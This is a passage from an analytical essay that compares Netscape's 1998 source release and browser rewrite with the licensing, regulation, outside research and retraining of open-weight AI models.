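Moonshot has a good chance of enforcing the revenue condition, because the companies it covers are easy to find. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and predicts that it will cover almost every cloud company that resells models. Moonshot is seeking up to 30 per cent of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting K3, according to a Reuters report summarised in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*. Even in these talks, the parties have yet to settle how anyone would audit usage. Moonshot has less chance of enforcing the naming rule. An earlier model, Kimi K2, also had one (Willison 2026), but Lambert finds that such rules have largely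 never stuck.

Restrictions on use are harder to enforce than either. Several companies offer Muse Spark Open through their own servers, and they can close the account of a customer who breaks Meta's policy. But Meta advertises that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers, and someone who runs it at home has no account to close and sends Meta no record of what they asked. The licence is also unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime, who already risks far heavier penalties than those for breaking it.

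The legal footing is also uncertain, and Lambert notes that much of this is untested in court. Netscape's licences rested on copyright, which clearly covers code that people write, but it's unsettled whether copyright covers weights that a training program produces. If it doesn't, a developer may have to rely on contract law, which would be little help against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to the terms. Google's terms for its early Gemma models allowed the company to restrict use remotely, but it dropped those terms with Gemma 4 and adopted the same permissive licence as gpt-oss.

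Z.ai's condition is unusual because it concerns security. Z.ai could use it, for example, to require a big host to watch for abuse. noze explains that Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works, so the review's value depends largely on whether Z.ai takes it seriously. The threshold is also oddly placed, because a host with $10 billion in revenue probably has a security department already, while a small, careless host needs no review.

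### The law in late 2026

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what developers of general-purpose models must document and disclose. Constantin explains that "genuinely open-source" models are exempt from some of these requirements. The exemption does not apply to models that the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect society as a whole.

As passed in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights in use at a time and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. With 42 billion weights in use, Muse Spark Open would pass that threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its size. Even below the threshold, its commercial conditions might disqualify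 it from the exemption. The exemption therefore mainly helps smaller models with permissive licences, and it gives a developer little legal reason to publish its strongest model's weights.

The US government considered banning open weights but decided against it, according to Mozilla's September 2026 report. Nolan reported that on August 10 Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that he thought benefited "foreign labs". Zimmermann had made much the same complaint about encryption, and the strength of Chinese open-weight models gave some support to Zuckerberg's argument.

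Some members of Congress are now more worried about those Chinese models than about American releases. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on how widely US companies have adopted the Chinese models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. These recommendations are not law, and they would govern who may use a model, which is easier to police in a government contractor than in a private home.

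On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A Chinese laboratory could therefore keep sharing weights it has already published, but it might need a licence before publishing new ones. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

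The encryption rules failed partly because ten Australians could easily replace what Netscape had cut, using software that two of them had already written. Training a substitute for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 takes far more money and computing power, and few organisations can do it. If the United States alone banned open weights, Chinese laboratories would probably continue to supply them. If China also began to refuse licences, there might be nobody ready to supply a replacement.

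## What outside contributors gave back

Frank Hecker had told Netscape's managers that a company short of programmers could get help from people it didn't employ. A year after the release, some outsiders had contributed, but Netscape's own staff were still doing nearly all the work.

### The first year

Jamie Zawinski, one of the programmers who first proposed publishing the code, resigned on April 1, 1999, a year into the project. In a letter explaining why, quoted by CNET (Festa, 1999), he counted "about a hundred full-time Netscape developers, and about thirty part-time outsiders" and concluded that the project still belonged to Netscape.

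The thirty outsiders were 23 per cent of the people, but they supplied much less of the working time. If each gave one day in five, which is only a guess, together they did the work of six full-time programmers.

Zawinski thought Netscape should have shipped version 5.0 within six months of publishing the source, and he took part of the blame for its failure to do so. He also complained that Netscape had grown large and slow, and he disliked AOL, which had completed its purchase of the company two weeks before he left. The Register (1999) doubted that his departure would help Mozilla become independent of its owner. But Zawinski did not blame open source. His biggest fear was that people would treat Mozilla's troubles as typical of it, though he warned that no company could rescue a dying project by sprinkling it with the "magic pixie dust" of open source.

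Hecker's *Mozilla at One* (1999) gave a more hopeful account the next day. James Clark, an expert on XML, a format for structured data, had contributed a parser to read it. Adam Lock had written a component that let other Windows programs use Mozilla's engine. Christopher Seawood had contributed a new system for building the browser on Linux, and a small group had made good progress on a version for IBM's OS/2 operating system. An AOL manager told Festa about another developer who had sent in sixty bug patches.

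Several of these contributions were fairly self-contained. Clark, for instance, could write a parser without understanding the rest of the browser. Outsiders seem to have found it easier to add new parts to Communicator than to change its existing code.

Hecker also thought counting programmers missed much of the benefit. He credited advice from some of the world's leading experts on web standards with making the unfinished browser follow those standards more closely than any other. Companies that wanted to use the engine in their own products tested it and reported bugs. Before the source release, Netscape had designed its products privately and shown the public a test version when it was often too late to change much. Afterward, it heard objections before anyone had written the code. Zawinski agreed that the right feedback could be worth far more than source code, so the two men disagreed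 more about how much a project could achieve without shipping anything than about the value of outsiders.

The journalist Rachel Chalmers suspected that Hecker was doing "a little damage control". Hecker replied online that nobody had asked him to write the review, and that he would have left out much of it if he had wanted to make the project look good. He thought Zawinski had expected too many contributions too soon.

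A comparison with Apache, a web server developed without one company in charge, gives some support to Hecker's view. Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2002) found in *Two case studies of open source software development* that Apache's top 15 developers had written 80 per cent of its code. By that standard, thirty outsiders was not a small number. But Mozilla was a much larger project, and they describe it as a hybrid that kept many of the coordination methods of a commercial project. They also found that Mozilla's developers seemed more productive than those on commercial projects, possibly because they worked with an outside community.

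Mozilla's staff objected to measuring openness by head count. They pointed out that if Netscape withdrew all but 20 of its developers, outsiders would outnumber insiders, yet losing 80-odd people would set the project back. That is a fair answer to the charge that nobody outside Netscape cared. It also shows how heavily the project depended on one company's payroll, since outsiders had added to the paid work without replacing much of it. That dependence matters a good deal for a developer's safety position.

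### Why more people did not join

People who disagreed about much else agreed that one cause was the lack of a working browser for volunteers to improve. Eric Raymond, whose essay had encouraged Netscape to publish its code, wrote in *Epilog* (2000) that Mozilla had broken a basic rule of open development by not giving contributors something they could easily run and see working. Hecker had left this off his own list of causes. After thaths linked to the review in *Mozilla at One*, a post on the discussion site Slashdot, a reader there complained about the omission, and Hecker admitted that he had "stupidly" forgotten it.

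In the same discussion, another reader wanted to add a menu option for deleting the last bookmark, but the new browser wasn't far enough along for that. A third used Netscape almost every day and would gladly have fixed small things in it, but the source he could download was for a different version. Many volunteers start by fixing something that annoys them in a program they already rely on, and Netscape had not published the source of the browser they relied on.

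Even people willing to work on unfinished code had trouble building it. Raymond recalled that for more than a year they needed a licence for Motif, a proprietary library. Hecker listed a difficult build system, missing or outdated documentation, and code that changed so often that it might be stable one day and not the next. One Slashdot reader gave up on making a small browser for a computer with an Alpha processor because he couldn't get the code to compile. Another, however, said he had built it without trouble on an ordinary PC with only 16 megabytes of memory, a quarter of the official minimum for Windows.

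The conflict between Netscape's licence and the GPL also kept away programmers working on GNOME, a desktop for Linux that needed a browser component.

Netscape's control of the project also led outsiders to believe that the company didn't want their help. Hecker thought they were wrong, but he could see why they believed it. Netscape's programmers still sometimes discussed designs on internal forums. Baker remembers giving the remaining private mailing lists long, awkward names so that employees would have to think before using them. Netscape's managers also kept formal control of releases until after Netscape 6 came out in November 2000. Hecker thought the company couldn't get it right, because people would accuse it of dominating the project if it hired more developers and of abandoning the project if it withdrew them.

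Opening the project further also took work. Mozilla required an approved review before anyone, employee or volunteer, could add code, and later added a second review to check how each change fitted the whole program. Even volunteers' patches therefore took up the time of the project's best programmers, who were scarce. Baker calls the second reviewer's role "a lousy job", since it took these programmers away from writing their own code.

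Outside participation did grow, as Mozilla (1999) had predicted it would when the software became more stable. In July 2003 Tilkov (2003), in *Netscape*, quoted a report that volunteer programmers had begun to outnumber Netscape's. By then the project had a usable browser, better documentation and control of its own releases. Since all three had changed, we can't tell which problem had been holding volunteers back.

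### How far one change can reach

Another explanation is that the code was too tangled for a newcomer to change safely. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005) found a way to measure how tangled code is. They compared early Mozilla with Linux, which had developed as an open project, and then followed Mozilla through a redesign meant to make it more modular, so that people could work on one part without disturbing the others.

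One of their measures is propagation cost, the share of a program that a change to one file could reach on average. To calculate it:

1. Draw a square grid with one row and one column for each source file.
2. Fill a cell if the file in that row depends on the file in that column. Count every file as depending on itself.
3. Follow the chains. If A depends on B, and B depends on C, fill the cell for A and C too.
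4. Divide the filled cells by all the cells.

Suppose a program has four files: A depends on B, B on C, and C on D. The grid has 16 cells. The table shows which are filled, and what happens if a programmer removes B's dependence on C.

| File | Depends on, in the full chain | Depends on, with the middle link cut |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| B | B, C, D | B |
| C | C, D | C, D |
| D | D | D |
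| Filled cells | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Propagation cost | 62.5 per cent | 37.5 per cent |

Someone who changes D has to worry about all four files in the full chain, but only about C and D once the link is cut.

Propagation cost is the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect. MacCormack and colleagues put it at about 17 per cent for the first public Mozilla code, against about 5 per cent for a version of Linux of similar size. After the redesign in late 1998, Mozilla's figure was below 3 per cent, so a newcomer would have had far less to learn before changing anything.

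The 2006 journal version of *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* concludes from this that releases of proprietary software are likely to fail unless the product has an "architecture for participation". Similarly, Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, said he couldn't have done with Windows what he did with Linux, even if he had been given the source, according to O'Reilly's *The Architecture of Participation* (2004).

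But the measurements don't quite prove that. The study covers two programs and describes its results as exploratory. Mozilla's code was also already more modular than Linux's a few months before Zawinski counted thirty outside contributors. A cleaner structure may have been necessary for wider participation, but it did not attract many contributors by itself, at least while the browser was unfinished. The code also did not stay simple. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (2013) found that changing a randomly chosen file in Firefox could affect, on average, 10 files directly and more than 2,300 indirectly.

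A language model would score badly on the same measure. Each of its layers works on the output of the earlier ones, so if we treat the layers as files, a stack of *L* layers is a chain like the one in the table. It has *L*(*L* + 1)/2 filled cells out of *L*², which gives a propagation cost of (*L* + 1)/(2*L*). For 60 layers that is 50.8 per cent, about three times the figure for Netscape's tangled code. The model also takes each word it produces as input for the next, so its last layer can influence its first, which pushes the figure towards 100 per cent.

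This comparison is rough because propagation cost counts everything a change could affect, and the actual effects may be much smaller. For example, when Wang and colleagues gave GPT-J a false location for the Eiffel Tower, its answers about the Louvre hardly changed in prompts that didn't mention the tower. But Mozilla's programmers could reduce the risk for newcomers by reorganising their files, while a developer has no comparable way to sort a trained model into parts that outsiders can work on separately.

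### What outsiders can add to a model

Open-weight developers avoid the problem that most discouraged Mozilla's volunteers, because people can run a model on the day its weights are released and start changing whatever annoys them. But the developers have difficulty later, when they want to use those changes.

Outsiders can contribute most easily to the software around a model. Programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp, which load a model's weights and run them, are ordinary source code. Outsiders can submit patches, and maintainers can read, test and merge them, much as Mozilla's reviewers did. A patch that speeds up one of these programs makes many developers' models cheaper to run.

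Outsiders can improve safety this way too, such as by writing better filters for questions and answers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, treats safety as at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model, and calls for more open research and tools. A developer can install a good outside filter on its own servers but can't make people who run the released weights themselves use it, so the filter improves the hosted service more reliably than it improves the release.

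Fine-tuned variants are harder for a model's developer to use than software patches. A patch lists the lines to remove and add, and a programmer can usually apply two patches if they change separate parts of a program. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights. The developer can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the change, and can add the changes from two variants together, but the resulting model may not behave like either variant.

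For example, suppose a toy model multiplies its input by two weights, both set to 1. Two volunteers each want it to double its input. One changes the first weight to 2, and the other changes the second to 2. Both variants work, but if the developer adds both changes to the original, the model multiplies its input by 4.

Anyone can spot a mistake in a model with two weights, but with billions, the developer has to merge the variants and test the result. Some methods for combining models work well, but they don't let developers review a change line by line and reject the part they don't want. A variant may also have lost something its maker never checked. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

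Variants of a model also go out of date. A patch to one version of a browser often works on the next, perhaps with small changes, because most of the code is the same. If a developer trains its next model from scratch, the weights in the old variant are no use to it. The developer can still reuse the volunteer's training examples and method if the volunteer shares them. The Apache licence on gpt-oss, unlike Netscape's, doesn't require anyone to share changes, so a company can fine-tune the model and sell the result without giving anything back.

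Hecker valued public development because people could object to a design before Netscape had built it. Most open-weight developers work the way Netscape did before 1998. They choose the data and train the model in private, and outsiders can comment only on the finished product. Those comments may improve the next model, but they come too late to change the released one. Projects such as OLMo also publish their data and code, which at least lets outsiders examine the earlier choices and suggest different ones.

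### Safety research on open weights

For safety, published research is probably the most valuable thing outsiders give back. Tse and colleagues point out that some of this research requires the weights, because a developer's servers normally return only a model's answers, not the calculations behind them.

A typical experiment in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, needs those calculations. Suppose researchers want to know how a model represents the difference between a polite reply and a rude one. They run it on many examples of each, record the numbers that one layer produces, and average them for each group. They subtract the rude average from the polite one to get a list of numbers, *v*. They then run the model again and replace that layer's output *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. If the replies become more polite as *α* rises, *v* is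 related to politeness. If nothing happens, the difference they found may have been a coincidence. Without the weights, outsiders can't record or replace a layer's output unless the developer arranges it for them.

Researchers can also compare models at different stages of training. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) examined 23 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama and gpt-oss families, with 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights. Some were base models, not yet trained to act as assistants. Others were finished assistants or models fine-tuned only to moderate content for safety. The set contains no base version of gpt-oss, so the researchers could not follow that family from its base stage. A developer that publishes only its finished model limits what outsiders can learn about how training shaped it.

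*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) is the best recent count of how much research uses open weights, and it covers science as a whole. Dunivin searched 21 million articles and found 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model in the research. A program first searched for model names. Trained classifiers then removed false matches (Solar is a model, but the word usually refers to the sun) and papers that only mentioned a model or used one to help with the writing.

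Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models from papers that used several, and treated the use of several as a rough sign of research on AI itself. In the first half of 2026, 87.2 per cent of the papers with several families included at least one open-weight family, compared with 44.0 per cent of the papers with a single family. Dunivin did not count alignment or interpretability papers separately. The 87.2 per cent figure is probably the closer guide to them, but it may exaggerate how much they depend on open weights, because a paper that compares ten models may include an open one for completeness.

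Some developers get much more of this attention than others. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 62.1 per cent of the 2026 papers that covered several model families, nearly as many as OpenAI's GPT models. Gpt-oss appeared in 6.4 per cent and Kimi in 4.8 per cent. Llama fell from 58.7 per cent in 2024 to 41.3 per cent in 2026. A company that publishes weights in the hope of free research may therefore get little, especially if its model is too large for a university to run. This concentration is also a scientific problem, because a result from Qwen may not hold for other models. For instance, researchers found a few critical weights in OLMo but not in the Qwen model they tested.

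It is much harder to find out whether developers use the results. Tse and colleagues list alignment research, replication and independent scrutiny among the benefits of open weights, but they give no figures for how often a developer has changed a model because of them. Their framework is a small piece of evidence. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, wrote it with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, with advice from outside researchers. The framework's list of risks includes findings from research on open models, so at least one developer has used such findings in its written guidance, though that doesn't establish that it trains its models differently.

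If a developer keeps its safety training secret, an outsider who has proposed an improvement can test whether the next model behaves better, but may never learn whether the developer used their idea. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for their most capable open-weight models, and perhaps little incentive to be open about how they manage the risks.

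Advocates can also overstate what the research is worth. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, and then turn to models at or near the frontier. But the report's sentence is about models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous", and even for those models, it makes the judgment depend on how much risk decision-makers will accept. The research is a benefit, but that passage can't support the claim that it outweighs the risk of publishing a dangerous model.

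Other developers can also use what researchers learn from published weights. Anthropic can read a paper about Qwen and apply it to Claude without publishing any weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research among the benefits of open-weight models. Because the gap between open and closed models is only months, many of the lessons should carry over to closed ones. That is good for AI safety in general and a respectable reason to publish weights, but the company that publishes them gains an advantage over its competitors mainly when researchers find something specific to its own model. Even then, it has to pay people who can reproduce the result and retrain the model, just as Mozilla needed Netscape's programmers to review volunteers' patches.

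## The decision to rewrite the browser and what it cost

In March 1998 Netscape published the unfinished source of Communicator 5.0. That summer it was developing two layout engines, and it planned to ship 5.0 with an improved version of the old one and introduce the new one later. In October the project dropped the old engine and much of the browser around it, and Netscape never released 5.0.

### Mariner and Gecko

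Mariner was the code name for the work on the old engine. That engine drew a page without keeping a record of its structure, as Eich explained in *Gecko Changes Everything*. When a user narrowed the window, the browser had to process the whole page again from a stored copy. Mariner kept the structure, so the browser could move the existing pieces to fit the new width.

In *Mariner*, a page written to attract volunteers, Toshok and Ranjan describe how the Mariner project changed table layout. The engine laid out each cell twice. The first pass treated the cell as if it had unlimited room, to find out how much space the contents needed. After measuring every cell this way, the engine set their sizes and laid out the contents again to fit. Version 4.0 went back to the HTML for the second pass, while Mariner only had to adjust positions, which was much faster. Two people were working on this,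 two more on style sheets, and another on giving scripts access to the page. Toshok and Ranjan admit that the code was convoluted.

The new engine started outside Netscape. *1999*, by MacManus, reports that Peter Linss and Rick Gessner designed its ancestor in 1995, and that Netscape bought their company, Digital Style, in 1997. The engine had several names, including Raptor and NGLayout, before Netscape settled on Gecko in December 1998. The team's public schedule, *nglayout project* (1998), gives February 1, 1998, as the start of development, two months before Netscape published any source code.

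By August 1 Gecko could display the top 100 websites, but only in a bare test window. The target for mid-September was for the engine to last at least an hour, on average, while a program loaded one site after another. A program loads pages far faster than a person does, but an engine that had yet to meet that target was still far from being a product.

### The petition

Web developers wanted the new engine for its support of two standards. Cascading Style Sheets (CSS) let them control the appearance of many pages at once, and the Document Object Model (DOM) let a script change part of a page after it had loaded. Netscape's and Microsoft's existing browsers supported these badly and in different ways, which led many developers to write their pages twice. The Web Standards Project, a group of developers, estimated that such incompatibilities added at least 25 per cent to the cost of a site.

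In September 1998 the Web Standards Project started a petition called "I Want My NGLayout!" Its announcement, *WSP Urges Netscape to Include Standards-Friendly Layout Engine into Navigator 5.0*, noted that Netscape planned to release version 5.0 later that year without the new engine. Thousands of people signed. A month later, the group's *Netscape Joins Web Standards Project* (1998) celebrated a victory and reported that Netscape officials gave developers a good part of the credit.

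The source release made this campaign easier. Both engine teams described their plans on Mozilla's public website, and Tech Monitor quoted the Mariner page when it reported that the new engine would probably miss version 5.0. A company working in private could have kept that secret. Hecker later cited the change of engine as an example of public feedback saving Netscape from a dumb decision.

Eich remembers more of an internal argument. He was involved in a plan nicknamed "Hawaii" (as in *Five-O*), which included Mariner and would have returned Netscape to the market sooner without a total rewrite. Netscape's managers rejected it under the influence of the Gecko team. The petition therefore strengthened a group inside the company that already wanted the same thing, and it's hard to say whether the managers would have decided differently without the petition.

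### What the roadmap threw out

In the roadmap he published on October 26, Eich planned to replace far more than the layout engine. Netscape had maintained separate interfaces for different operating systems. Mozilla would replace them with a single one, describing its menus and windows in markup similar to that of web pages and drawing them with Gecko. The page editor also had to be replaced because it depended so closely on the old engine.

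Eich noted that Netscape's mail code had "never arrived" in the public project, so Mozilla would design a new mail program with outside help. Hecker explained that many of Netscape's mail programmers had been busy with Communicator 4.5, a proprietary update of the existing product. This part of the delay came from Netscape's need to keep selling a product, and it would also have held up a version 5.0 built on the old engine.

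Eich expected most of the modules behind the interface to survive. In 2013, he called the result a "near-total rewrite" and named only two parts that had survived, the JavaScript engine and a library that helped the browser run on different systems.

The new engine made some of this work necessary. Hecker wrote that many other parts had to change to communicate with it, and List Apart's *Netscape Bites Bullet* said that Gecko required a complete rewrite of the browser. But building a new cross-platform interface was also a choice, and it caused problems. Spolsky, in *Netscape Goes Bonkers*, complained that Netscape 6 had rebuilt every button and text box instead of using the ones Windows supplied. Right-clicking in a text box no longer opened a menu, and the browser ignored the large fonts and high-contrast colours that some users with poor sight had chosen.

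The surviving accounts don't show exactly how much of the delay came from the engine, the interface or mail, partly because each held up the others. The dates give some idea. The first build to combine Gecko with the new interface appeared in March 1999, as Festa reported, seven months after Gecko could display popular sites by itself. Ben Goodger, a volunteer Netscape later hired, remembered that in early 1999 "you could barely browse or read mail". Netscape 6 came out more than a year and a half later.

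An article excerpted in Linux Today's *what went wrong with mozilla* blamed this stretch on the team's ambition. It argued that Gecko had been in good shape for nearly a year while the team insisted on building a whole platform with its own interface, mail program and scripting. That explanation is probably largely right, but Gecko also needed more work. Eich recalls that its programmers had divided the code with too many layers of abstraction, and that removing them took years. A browser without mail might have come out sooner, but not as early as the spring of 1999.

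### The schedule and how it slipped

| Date of forecast | What Netscape or Mozilla expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | Version 5.0 on the old engine by the end of the year | Mozilla dropped the old engine in October |
| April 1999 | A test version of 5.0 by July and a product by the end of the year | A preview of Netscape 6 appeared in April 2000, and the product on November 14 |
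| September 2000 | Mozilla 1.0 in about the second quarter of 2001 | Mozilla 1.0 appeared on June 5, 2002 |

Festa reported the April 1999 forecast. By October, AOL had quietly postponed version 5.0, according to an article excerpted in Webster's *TIME Digital* (1999). Eich (2000) gave the last forecast in *mozilla development roadmap* and warned that every date in it might slip.

Netscape 6 shipped nearly 25 months after the first roadmap, and even that understates how long the rewrite took. Eich says that ordinary Netscape staff begged the company not to ship it, but senior managers needed to show AOL that their bet on Gecko was paying off. Mozilla 1.0, which in Eich's words "didn't suck", came 43 months after the roadmap.

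Eich also says that anyone sane could have predicted in October 1998 that the rewrite would take three or four years, but this was less obvious at the time. Hecker recalled that the people making the decision expected version 5.0 to slip by "at least a few months". In July 2000 the Web Standards Project (2000) complained that while it waited, Navigator 4 "rots on the market like unrefrigerated cabbage", and told Netscape that it would never have asked for a fully standards-compliant browser if it had known that Netscape couldn't deliver one in under two years.

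### The case against starting again

In April 2000, Joel Spolsky, a programmer who co-founded a software company that year, published the best-known attack on the rewrite, *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*. He called the rewrite the "single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make.

The argument begins with why old code looks ugly. A function that ought to be simple has grown to two pages, and a newcomer can't see why. Many of the odd lines are bug fixes. One handles a computer that is short of memory, another a user who pulls out a floppy disk while the program is reading it. Each bug may have taken weeks of use to find, even if the fix was only a couple of characters long. A programmer who deletes the function loses those fixes and may not know they ever existed.

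Lou Montulli, one of the original Navigator programmers, wrote to Spolsky to agree, and said the rewrite was a major reason he left Netscape. His example was the browser's code for FTP, an older system for transferring files. Three years of tuning had produced 5,000 lines that could read 60 types of FTP server. If a rewrite had an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each type right, it would fail on three of the 60 on average, and the chance that all of them worked would be 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent.

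Spolsky also thought a rewrite gave competitors two or three years in which the company had nothing new to sell. Microsoft had once tried and failed to rewrite Word from scratch, but it still had a product because it had kept improving the old version. Spolsky recommended improving the existing program gradually, by moving badly placed code and rewriting only the slow parts.

The dates support most of this, but not Spolsky's claim that the decision set Netscape back three years. Three years is roughly the time between version 4.0, in mid-1997, and the preview of Netscape 6, and well over a year of that had passed before the October roadmap. A better comparison is with the version 5.0 that Netscape would otherwise have shipped. If 5.0 had come out on time at the end of 1998, the rewrite delayed the next major release by about 22 months. If it had been six months late, which seems likely given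 the missing mail code, the delay was about 16 months. Measured to Mozilla 1.0 instead, the delay was about three years or more, so Spolsky's figure is a reasonable estimate of the wait for a good browser.

### The replies

The technical defence of the rewrite was that the old engine could not support modern standards. This was a slight overstatement, because Mariner had added the missing record of a page's structure and its programmers had begun building a DOM on top of it. But they aimed to support only enough of the standard for what developers wanted at the time, and both Hecker and A List Apart expected a browser built on the old code to be little better than version 4 in this respect. Full support would have taken much longer and might have required a new engine anyway.

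Netscape had a good reason to build Gecko, but that doesn't explain why it had to abandon version 5.0 before Gecko was ready. A commenter on Eich's blog argued that cancelling Mariner, the update to the old engine, did more harm than the rewrite. Toshok and Ranjan had planned at least one major release on that engine. Eich replied that killing Mariner and starting over were "two sides of the same coin", because managers and too many engineers preferred a new start.

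Netscape could still have released Mariner and Gecko separately. About five of the project's roughly one hundred developers were working on Mariner. Hecker objected that two parallel releases would have made the schedule longer and more complicated. They might have delayed Gecko by some months, but given what happened, Netscape would probably have been wise to accept the delay. Eich, however, doubts that an improved version 5.0 would have beaten Internet Explorer, which came with Windows.

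Rob Landley, an open-source programmer, thought Spolsky's rule suited companies better than open-source projects. In *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, Landley pointed out that programmers can record the reason for every change, that the people who first wrote open-source code tend to stay around to answer questions, and that somebody else can maintain the old version during the rewrite.

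Netscape had only some of these advantages. Eich labelled the old code in the public archive so that anyone could find it and continue developing it, but warned that it would gradually stop working as the modules it shared with the new browser changed. The people who understood the old code were mostly employees, and some of them, including Montulli, left. Landley's points apply better to Linux, which had been developed in public, than to a company's product whose source had been public for seven months.

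Firefox, which used Gecko, became the first serious competitor to Internet Explorer in years. Eich (2005), in *new roadmaps*, judged that the rewrite was a mistake for a commercial company but necessary for Mozilla, because it gave newcomers new parts of the code to work on. The code did become much more modular, as the earlier measurements of propagation cost show. But Firefox 1.0 appeared six years after the 1998 roadmap, and AOL had closed Netscape's browser division 16 months before that. Mozilla benefited from a rewrite whose burden fell mostly on Netscape, which is roughly what Eich concluded.

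Firefox also doesn't prove that a rewrite was necessary. In a discussion on LWN's *Ten Years Ago Today* (2008), one reader thought Netscape could have overhauled the browser one subsystem at a time. Another pointed out that Opera had gone from nothing to a public release in about two years, so Netscape had some reason to expect a rewrite to go better than it did.

### Would a closed Netscape have rewritten its browser?

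Netscape would probably have rewritten the browser even without releasing its source, though perhaps later. It had bought the ancestor of Gecko in 1997 and put a team on it before publishing any code. It had also tried to build a browser in Java with Sun Microsystems, but gave up when Sun didn't provide the money and Java proved too slow. Netscape therefore already wanted to start again before the source release. MacManus recounts that in late 1999 the columnist Mike Cusumano first questioned whether open source was causing the delay, then within a couple of weeks blamed Netscape for not redesigning the browser earlier.

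The release affected when the rewrite happened and how much it included. It gave the standards campaigners information they could use, and it took programmers off version 5.0 for the winter to remove code that Netscape couldn't publish. Because of the release, Eich's roadmap also put the needs of outside programmers ahead of the habits of Netscape's own and replaced the proprietary Motif library with an open one. These changes made the project easier to join but added to the work.

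If Netscape had kept its source closed, it might well have kept to the Mariner plan, shipping version 5.0 on the old engine and Gecko afterwards. It might also have dropped that plan in private, with the same managers and the same Gecko team arguing for the change. The source release was responsible for a modest share of the lost time, but most of it was due to the decision not to ship an interim version.

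### Rewriting and retraining

AI developers regularly do something that sounds like a rewrite when they train a new model from scratch, discard the old weights, and offer the new model instead. Sometimes they train an existing model further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, which is more like Mariner.

Spolsky's objection about lost time mostly doesn't apply to training a new model. During training, the developer can keep selling the old model and improving it with fine-tuning, much as Microsoft kept working on the old Word. If the new model turns out badly, the developer doesn't have to release it. Training a large model is expensive, but nobody has to rewrite each of its abilities by hand, so a developer can replace a model far more often than Netscape could replace a browser.

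The loss of old fixes is closer to what happened at Netscape. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives dangerous advice about mixing two cleaning products, and fine-tunes it on examples of better answers. The repair is in the old weights, and a model trained from scratch won't have it. But the developer can keep the examples and reuse them, whereas Montulli's successor had to work out what each fix was for from 5,000 lines of code. If the developer also keeps the question that exposed the problem, it can check whether the repair worked on the new model. Landley's advice to record the reason for every change is even more useful for weights, because nobody can recover the reason by reading them.

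Only part of a safety evaluation carries over to a new model. Say a developer asks its old model 1,000 harmful questions and the model refuses 990. The developer can reuse the questions but not the result, so it has to test the new model on all of them. Even if the new model also refuses 990, it may fail on a different ten, and a filter designed around the old failures could miss the new ones.

A rewrite can also break things that nobody thought to test. The Gecko team checked its engine against the top 100 websites, but Netscape still shipped a browser in which familiar keyboard shortcuts didn't work. Users of a model come to rely on behaviour that the developer may never have noticed, such as the way it lays out a table or how readily it expresses uncertainty. Deliberate changes caused a similar problem for Netscape's customers. When the company replaced its own version of the DOM with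 the standard one, A List Apart warned that developers who had built pages around the old version would have to recode them.

Publishing an old model's weights doesn't oblige the developer to build its next model from them. Netscape's licence protected people's right to keep using the published code, but the project still abandoned the old engine after seven months.

Publishing a model's weights takes away the developer's power to retire it. The developer of a closed model can shut down the old version and move everyone to one that has passed newer safety tests. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep running the old version, and testing the new one doesn't show whether the old one is safe. Some users will want to keep the old version. A hospital that has spent months checking how a model summarises patients' notes may prefer the version it knows. If it has the weights, it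 can keep that version, along with any flaws its checks missed.

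## Why Netscape lost its users

Netscape's browser, Navigator, accounted for more than 80 per cent of browser use at the start of 1996 and 3.4 per cent by August 2002. By the time Netscape published its source code, about a third of the way through that period, it was already losing users quickly, mainly because Microsoft had gained control over how people got a browser. The project began the rewrite seven months after the release, so either decision could look like the cause of the decline that followed.

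### The browser's share from 1996 to 2004

No single firm measured browser use for the whole period. The best early figures are in the findings of fact that a federal judge filed in November 1999 in the antitrust case *United States v. Microsoft* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). The judge relied partly on estimates Microsoft had used in its own planning and on data from AdKnowledge, which delivered advertisements to websites and, one day a month, recorded which browser displayed each one. AdKnowledge undercounted AOL's subscribers, most of whom used Internet Explorer, because AOL stored copies of pages they had visited and AdKnowledge couldn't detect return visits to those pages. Correcting for this would raise Internet Explorer's share in the third quarter of 1998 by about 5 per cent.

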